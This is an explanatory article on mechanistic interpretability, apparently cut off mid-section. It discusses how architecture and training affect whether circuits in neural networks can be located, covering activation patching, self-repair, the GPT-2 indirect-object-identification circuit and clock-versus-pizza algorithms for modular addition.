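# How architecture and training determine whether a neural network contains a mechanism that can be found

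## What does it mean for a model to contain a mechanism that can be found?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in small steps until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Developers choose the training procedure but not the internal method the trained network uses to solve a task, so researchers have to look for that method afterwards. Many of their tools rely on the assumption that a small set of parts produces each behaviour, and that someone with access to the weights can locate and test those parts.

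One model can contain a mechanism that researchers can find while another model that behaves the same way does not. For example, two language models might both complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In one model, researchers find a handful of parts that can nearly do the task on their own, and the model loses the ability when they switch those parts off. In the other, they run the same tests and find no such group. That model may have no compact mechanism for the task, or the tests may have missed it. If it has none, the reason must lie in its design or training.

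Real pairs are less clear-cut. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B, which writes text from left to right, with Dream-7B, which started from Qwen's weights and was trained further to fill in masked words. On sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, Qwen is right 95.6% of the time and Dream 90.2%. In Qwen a few components point strongly to personal names, while in Dream the evidence is spread over many components that point less strongly. Kong and colleagues compared only the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in each model and do not treat these as complete circuits, so Dream may still have a compact mechanism that their comparison did not isolate. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found a starker contrast. Removing one component destroyed most factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B,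 while the same loss in Pythia-1.4B required removing fifty, though these two models also differ in their training data.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the vectors it receives. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream.

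Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) both add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including that one. It then adds a weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position, giving more weight to values whose keys better match the query. A head "attends" to a word when that word's position gets much of the weight. An MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

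Leaving aside a rescaling step within each layer, the stream at the end is a plain sum:

final stream = token vector + (attention output + MLP output), added up over all layers

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive structure as one reason why transformers suit mechanistic analysis. Each component adds its own contribution, which a researcher can remove or replace while the rest of the model runs as usual.

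### Circuits and the tests for them

A model's mechanism for a behaviour is the internal computation that produces the behaviour. To describe a mechanism, researchers draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. They then look for a circuit, which is a subset of the nodes and edges that is enough to produce the behaviour.

The least selective test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution and measures what changes. One can replace the component's output with zero or, since zero has no special meaning inside the network, with its average over many inputs. Both remove everything the component carried. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its internal states reflect the prompt's language, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence concerns a location. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation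 patching*, point out that ablating a component has an effect if any of these matters. Activation patching is more selective because it copies an internal state from one run of the model into a run on a prompt that differs in one respect. Copying a state from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum run, for example, changes only the landmark.

A worked example shows what patching measures. Take the Mary sentence as the clean prompt. For the corrupted prompt, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose the clean run gives 3.0 and the corrupted run −1.0. In a third run the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one attention head with its output from the clean run, and the logit difference comes out at 2.2. Then

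recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 80%

One head restores four fifths of the behaviour. In another model, forty heads might contribute 2% each, so that patching any one of them moves the logit difference only from −1.0 to −0.92. If the effects add up, the forty together also restore 80%, but a search that tests one head at a time may detect none of them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In a model with 144 heads, where all the others do nothing, the single strong head is detected because its 80% effect is well above the threshold of about 14%. With the forty weak heads, the threshold is about 2.3%, so none of them is detected.

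The direction of the copying also matters. Pasting clean states into a corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted states into a clean run shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If the behaviour requires both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, but breaking A alone removes the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but breaking A alone has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that are part of the computation.

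These tests examine components one at a time or in small groups. To check a whole proposed circuit, researchers replace everything outside it, usually with average or corrupted states, and call the circuit faithful if it still reproduces the behaviour.

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal states, such as whether a name has already occurred in the sentence. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it takes an intervention such as patching.

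### A located mechanism: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example of a located mechanism, a circuit in GPT-2 small, which is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit performs indirect object identification, the task in the Mary sentence, where two names appear, one of them returns as the giver, and the model has to supply the recipient. GPT-2 small scores the recipient above the giver 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that carry out something close to this rule.

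| Class of head | Number | Role in the Mary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
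| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They found the name movers by patching only the direct route from each head to the logits. Patching the routes into the name movers identified the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), and tracing further back identified the heads that detect the repetition. They then tested the proposed roles. When a name mover attends fully to a name, that name is among the top five outputs in over 95% of samples, against under 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition signal depended more on where "John" first appeared than on the name itself. Inverting the position information alone changed the average logit difference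 from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that, on average, the model gave the wrong name the higher logit.

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. It also suggested a way to make the model fail: because the circuit works by detecting repetition, it should do worse when "Mary" also occurs twice. When an extra sentence about Mary was added to the prompt, the model ranked the giver's name above Mary's 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

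The account covers only attention heads, but GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. They found some whose removal left the two differing by as much as 3.09, which suggests that the circuit omits parts the model can use. The circuit's apparent size also depends on what is counted. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, while the original paper's figure of 1.1% counts pairs of a head and a token position.

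Even so, this is a good result by the standards of the field. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it with the same model, which gets 79.7% of the prompts right in that study's setup.

### Existing, localizable, findable

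People who speak of "finding the mechanism" often conflate three claims: that some computation produces the behaviour, that this computation can be localized, and that current methods can find it.

Some computation always produces the behaviour. The output follows from the input and the weights, so the entire model is a circuit for everything it does. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) makes this precise with the "soft circuit", which assigns to each connection in the model how much performance changes when that connection is ablated. A soft circuit exists for any model and task with a well-defined measure of performance, so the imaginary model with forty weak heads and GPT-2 small both have one.

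A mechanism is localizable if few enough components carry it that researchers can identify and test them. It is diffuse if it is spread over many components, each with a small effect. Whether a mechanism is localizable depends on the model and can depend on the type of component considered. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, take from the philosophy of the life sciences the idea that a mechanistic explanation first decomposes a task into sub-functions and then assigns each one to a part of the system. They argue that this assignment typically fails in densely connected networks because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps encode several unrelated concepts. Superposition is a serious obstacle to explaining a model neuron by neuron. GPT-2 small presumably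 has the same overlap among its neurons, but its sub-functions for indirect object identification can still be assigned to particular attention heads.

Present methods can miss a mechanism even when it is localizable. Researchers usually look for the smallest subgraph that keeps performance within a chosen margin when they ablate the rest of the network. Sun notes that an exact search for this subgraph is computationally intractable, and that the results of approximate searches can change with the performance measure and the margin. Standard tests can also miss parts of a known circuit. When Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, using swapped names and the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit requires both path patching, which follows single routes between components, and extensive manual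 inspection. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), differently structured circuits can serve the same function, so searches can also return different answers. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvement.

A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence for a diffuse mechanism only if it would probably have found a compact one. A successful search is more informative, because a circuit that passes the tests settles all three claims for the kind of input the researchers tried.

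### Ways of training a model

Training sends an error signal backwards from the output through the network and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training setups differ in which weights the signal may change and when.

In end-to-end training, developers train all parts of a system together on the final objective, so each part can adjust to the others. Freezing weights means not updating them during a given stage of training. A frozen part still computes, and the error signal can still pass through it to earlier trainable parts.

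An adapter is a small trained part that developers add to a pretrained network. For instance, to make a language model handle images, they may train an adapter that converts an image encoder's output into vectors the language model can process alongside its tokens. The pretrained language model is then called the backbone, and developers often freeze it. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead sits inside the network and changes an existing weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices to it.

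A modular pipeline consists of separate parts with fixed interfaces, which developers often train at different times. A voice assistant might chain a speech recogniser that outputs text, a language model that writes a reply, and a synthesiser that reads the reply aloud. If no error signal crosses the interfaces, training cannot adjust the internal workings of one part to suit the parts next to it.

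## How can a missing mechanism be told from a failed search?

Suppose a researcher thinks a compact circuit and a diffuse mechanism are equally likely, and uses a search method that never reports a circuit when the mechanism is diffuse. A failed search raises the probability of a diffuse mechanism from 50% to only 59% if the method finds 30% of compact circuits, but to 95% if it finds 95% of them. Researchers rarely know this detection rate for a large model, and redundancy can reduce it to nearly zero.

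### Redundancy and self-repair

Take a behaviour with a logit difference of 3.0 and two attention heads, A and B, either of which can produce it alone.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| A | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3.0 |

When two attention heads are interchangeable, removing either one alone makes it look irrelevant. Only removing both together shows that the whole behaviour depends on the pair. With three interchangeable heads, removing any two would also have no visible effect.

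Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so removing one that contributes to the logits can leave them unchanged only if something else in the model changes in response. Researchers call this self-repair. The standard example is the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured their effect. Removing the three name movers roughly tripled the eight backups' direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

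Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their remedy is to measure each head twice:

growth = (effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

A dormant backup has high growth, while an irrelevant head has none. Ranking the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small by growth placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. First removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%. The method therefore detects backups for a particular mechanism, but the researcher must already know part of that mechanism. Across four kinds of heads, its scores agreed only weakly with a separate measure of repair (average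 rank agreement of 0.12).

Self-repair also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared the resulting drop in the answer's logit with the layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to that logit when everything else stays fixed. At middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer restored some of this by contributing more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, restored the rest by lowering it less.

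Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models running on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the prediction even improved when they removed a helpful head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from backups. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies whatever remains.

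Self-repair weakens the evidence from ablation but doesn't make it worthless. Rushing and Nanda point out that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones should still stand out. They are more concerned about borderline components and about narrow tasks where repair may be complete.

If a training choice caused self-repair, developers might be able to make circuits easier to find by changing it. The main proposed cause has been dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suggested that it caused GPT-2's backup heads. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, since they found self-repair in a model that DeepMind trained without dropout, but dropout could still increase self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in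 Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one head grew as the researchers fine-tuned a model on indirect object identification. It names dropout as a possible cause but does not test this.

Dropout might even remove one source of self-repair. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A layer corrects less when the layer before it contributes less, so the effect of ablating the earlier layer understates what that layer wrote. The correction was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be because both apply dropout after the attention and MLP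 parts. None of these studies tested dropout's effect directly by training the same model with and without it.

### Circuits found where little was learned

Interpretability methods can also produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool, is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, and often use a language model to write and score the labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found automated scores similar to those for trained models. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so an autoencoder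 can find features that respond to particular words. A high score therefore does not show that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

A similar problem affects methods that begin with a proposed algorithm and look for it inside the network. For indirect object identification, the algorithm might contain a variable that records which of the two names is repeated as the giver. The researcher looks for a part of the internal state that seems to hold this variable, copies that part from one run into another, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Because the variable may not line up with individual neurons, the researcher first applies an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses the state in new coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps.

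Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the method can match almost any network to any algorithm for the task. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
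- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The trouble comes from the second and third conditions. Because the state still identifies the whole input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variable by itself and then select a state that gives the desired output. The researcher would then be crediting the network with a computation that the map performed.

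The theorem does not apply to untrained networks, which fail the last condition, and it does not guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues tested both points by training nonlinear maps to match Pythia models with random weights, ranging from 31 to 410 million parameters, to an algorithm for indirect object identification. The match was perfect on new examples at every size, although none of these networks could do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. Allowing only linear maps guards against this false positive, but it can miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form.

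### One behaviour, several circuits

A behaviour that has one compact circuit may have many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also tested two algorithms for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Both passed the copying test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 perfect mappings of the algorithms' variables onto the neurons.

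Language models show the same pattern. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues used a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue it with "D". They drew the tokens from four bands of training-data frequency and added a control set that mixed tokens at their natural frequencies. They ran three searches per token set in each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

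*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. A model may therefore have a single compact mechanism even when repeated searches disagree. The circuits differed between token-frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences need not mean that the model handles rare and common tokens differently, because connections that the search selected for only one band also helped on the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches within one band also returned different circuits.

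Agreement can also mislead, because one faithful circuit may contain several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits for addition and for entity binding (remembering which object is in which box). On a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A search on a mixture of the two tasks returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both.

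Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of single tasks. In only 43 of 136 pairs of circuits did each circuit work on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. This is compatible with the Pythia result, because changing how common the tokens are leaves the copying rule intact, while changing the sentence structure may require a different computation. Researchers need to test each circuit on the other's inputs, as well as compare their parts, to tell whether two circuits reflect one mechanism.

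### Does a capability have one circuit across model families?

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each of its expert layers uses only 8 of 64 subnetworks for a given token. The four tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a year later than a given one, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lives in. For each model and task, Xu selected attention heads with a particular attention pattern, removed them as a group, and compared the damage with the damage from removing random heads in the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy on indirect object identification, in percentage points, which looks very different across the models.

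| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu reports that no two of the twelve combinations of model and task share the same most important group of heads and show a similar effect from it. Xu concludes that the question of which circuit is behind a capability "has no one-circuit answer at the 1B-class scale".

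The evidence does not establish this. In Xu's own results for recalling cities, previous-token heads matter most in both OLMo and OLMoE. Removing them lowers accuracy by 32 points from a baseline of 79% in OLMo and by 37.6 points from 91% in OLMoE, a relative drop of about 41% in both.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE barely changes its accuracy on indirect object identification but cuts the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Measured by logit difference, these heads matter a good deal in all three models.

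Redundancy also complicates the comparison. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone raises accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowers it by 33. Removing both groups lowers it by 53 points, and on average the model then prefers the wrong name. Testing one group at a time can therefore give a misleading estimate of its importance. Xu also does not assemble complete circuits or test whether they are faithful, so the models could share a computation of which these heads perform only a part.

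The study also doesn't check its method against a known circuit. GPT-2 small is the one model in which researchers already knew what the method should find, but Xu leaves it out of the comparison. In Xu's test, it scored the recipient above the giver only 57% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. Xu does not explain the difference.

Xu studied only one trained copy of each model. In Xu's earlier experiment with a 51-million-parameter model, the heads that performed induction differed across six training runs that varied only in random seed. Some of the differences between families might therefore also appear between two copies of Pythia. Even so, the results give researchers reason not to assume that the heads found in one model will do the same job in another. They also show that an attention pattern is a poor guide to a head's role. When Xu removed the five Pythia heads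 that seemed most suited to recalling cities, accuracy rose by 37 points.

### A mechanism made of many small rules

A mechanism can be real and well understood without being compact. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) traced simple arithmetic in language models to many neurons that each detect a numerical pattern and raise the logits of the answers that fit it. For 47 + 35, one neuron might respond to sums between 80 and 90, and another to sums that end in 2. Together they favour 82.

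No single neuron in such a mechanism performs addition, so a search that tests neurons one by one could find nothing. Nikankin and colleagues grouped the neurons by type of rule and tested what the groups do together. Their account explains most of the models' accuracy on these problems, but it does not reduce to a short chain of parts like the one in GPT-2 small.

Whether a mechanism looks compact also depends on the unit of analysis. The addition circuit that Rai and colleagues found reproduces 92% of the behaviour with 5% of the connections between heads and MLPs. Because Llama-3.1-8B has over a thousand heads, that 5% still amounts to tens of thousands of connections. A claim that a mechanism is diffuse should state which units the researchers counted and how many they would have accepted as compact.

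### Checks for a claim of absence

Before claiming that a model has no compact circuit for a behaviour, researchers should make five checks.

1. Run the same search where the answer is known. The team behind *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the search detected the difference. The team also calculated the smallest effect its main test could reliably detect, which was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. Behaviours that researchers have deliberately trained into a model can serve the same purpose.

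2. Remove components together as well as singly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The method of Gong and colleagues needs only two measurements per head, but it requires a known starting set. If the search has found nothing at all, researchers can begin by removing large groups, such as all the heads in several neighbouring layers, and then divide any group that has an effect.

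3. Use methods that fail in different ways, such as patching in both directions and combining linear with nonlinear maps. How researchers score a circuit matters as well. In the Pythia copying study, keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the connections the search had chosen, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 points. A lenient score like this can hide the fact that a search has failed.

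4. Compare the result with random baselines. A network with random weights shows what the method reports when there is nothing to find, and random groups of components show how much damage any ablation of that size would do. In OLMo, removing the five heads that Xu selected for continuing sequences cost 81 points of accuracy, which looks decisive until one sees that five random heads from the same layer cost 57.5 on average.

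5. Repeat the search on models trained from different random seeds. If a compact circuit appears in some copies and not in others, the architecture does not rule it out. A claim that an architecture or training method makes mechanisms diffuse needs several copies of each kind of model.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for studying the whole course of training. They say most circuit research describes one finished model, often from a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and so cannot explain why a mechanism developed. They cite earlier work showing that induction heads form abruptly early in training, and a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that found high-level mechanisms stay consistent across checkpoints and model sizes. In their view, a science of AI should eventually let developers predict a model's properties, intervene during training, and design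 training that produces the properties they want.

Intermediate checkpoints also help distinguish a missing mechanism from a failed search. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model begins to learn indirect object identification only around training step 3,000, yet the most powerful nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues tried matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. A match that appears before the ability is better evidence of the map's flexibility than of a mechanism in the model. Conversely, if an ability appears suddenly and a search finds no change inside the model at that point, there is good reason to doubt the search. Developers of open models such as Pythia and OLMo publish the checkpoints this approach needs, but retraining a large model with several seeds is expensive.

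## Does architecture decide whether circuits and internal signals can be located?

Tiny networks trained on arithmetic take so little compute that researchers can change one design choice at a time and repeat the training many times. With large language models, they mostly compare existing model families, which differ in many ways at once.

### Clock and pizza: two algorithms for modular addition

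Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Some networks had ordinary attention. In others, the researchers fixed the attention weights at a constant, so attention could only add the two numbers' vectors.

Both kinds of network often learn to place the numbers on circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of network use these circles differently.

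| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place a and b on the circle | Place a and b on the circle |
| 2 | Multiply their coordinates to get the point at the angle w(a + b) | Average the two points |
| 3 | Score each possible answer c by how close it lies to that point | Find the line through the centre on which the average lies, and score each c by how well it fits that line |

The resulting scores are

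clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

A clock face shows why averaging works. The average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the average of 12 and 4. On a clock, both pairs add up to 4. So do 6 and 10, but their average lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. The average of every pair with this sum falls on the line through 2 and 8, and the network can use absolute values to treat the two ends of the line alike. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. The extra factor in the pizza score reflects this weakness by shrinking to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the clock.

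The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. Attention can do that because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. The pizza algorithm needs only sums and absolute values, which a network with constant attention can compute with its neurons.

Zhong and colleagues tested the two accounts on one network of each kind. With constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. They also measured the fraction of the variation in the correct answer's score that remained when the difference a − b was held fixed. This fraction should be low for a pizza, and it was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. The pizza method fails on numbers that are opposite each other on a circle. Using several circles with different frequencies makes up for this,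 because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

To find where one algorithm gives way to the other, the researchers mixed the two kinds of attention:

weights used = α × learned weights + (1 − α) × constant weights

As α rose from 0 to 1, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at a higher α. Some networks near the boundary may combine both algorithms.

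These results cover only the networks that arranged numbers on circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work, so the mechanism remained unidentified in most of these very small networks.

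### Are they really different algorithms?

Two later papers argue that clock and pizza are much the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, the numbers with remainder 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the numbers with remainder 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Up to 90, only 10 is on both lists.

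Each frequency in the networks acts like one division. Its neurons respond to a set of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, which narrows down the possible answers but doesn't determine the correct one. When the scores from several frequencies are added, the correct answer has the highest total. The sets are only approximate because 59 is prime and has no exact divisors to use. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score clearly above the others grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and the frequency counts in their trained networks followed this pattern.

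On this view, clock and pizza could still be different ways of carrying out one plan, as two programs can implement the same search with different data structures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the clock occurs in practice. They grouped the hidden neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs. With both constant and learned attention, the inputs formed a filled disc. Adding two points on a circle, the pizza's second step, produces this shape. They found the same disc in models that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of each algorithm. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds of attention produced almost the same distribution of neuron responses. The networks that differed had no attention and received the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together.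 Their neurons kept the two angles separate.

Zhong and colleagues mainly measured output scores and how these respond to small changes in the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues focused on what reaches the hidden neurons. The hidden-neuron measurements give good reason to doubt that attention switches a network between unrelated algorithms. But the measured differences in the outputs remain, so part of the dispute is about how large a difference must be to count as a new algorithm.

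Architecture has a clearer effect on how many parts the mechanism has. A network with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number uses every available frequency, which is 29 for sums modulo 59. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer, or letting the network learn its own vectors for the numbers, reduces this to a handful. They do not know why. Which frequencies remain depends partly on chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron and the random starting weights largely determine which one wins.

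A mechanism can also look diffuse because researchers describe it in the wrong coordinates. Earlier work on modular multiplication reported that transformers use all frequencies rather than a sparse set. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this difference from modular addition to the choice of basis. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base, because the exponents add. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A pattern that uses few frequencies when the numbers are ordered by exponent can spread across many when they are ordered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

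### Training alone can spread a mechanism out

Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, kept the architecture fixed and changed the learning rule. Their main network was trained to add modulo 31 and had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Under standard training, some neurons receive much weaker error signals than others. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, then reduces these neurons' weights until they hardly contribute. The altered rule gave every neuron in the first hidden layer an error signal of the same size.

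They measured the spread of the mechanism by an effective number of neurons:

effective number = (sum of strengths)² / (sum of squared strengths)

Here a neuron's strength is the size of its outgoing weights. The effective number of neurons is 100 if 100 neurons are equally strong and the rest have no outgoing weights. Equalizing the error signals raised this number from 154 to 254, and from 332 to 2,046 in a layer of 2,048 neurons. Test accuracy in the main network fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, and the algorithm stayed the same.

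Removing one neuron at a time would make these two networks look very different. In the network with equalized signals, the effect of removal is spread much more evenly across the neurons, and the network tolerates the loss of random neurons better. Researchers could still identify the same circular arithmetic in both networks because they already knew what to look for and could examine the neurons collectively, which is rarely possible in a language model.

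### Grouped-query attention

The main claim that architecture makes circuits in language models compact is about grouped-query attention. In standard attention each head has its own queries, keys and values, whereas in grouped-query attention several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Developers use it to save memory, because a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while it generates text. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 KV heads in each layer, so 6 query heads share each KV head.

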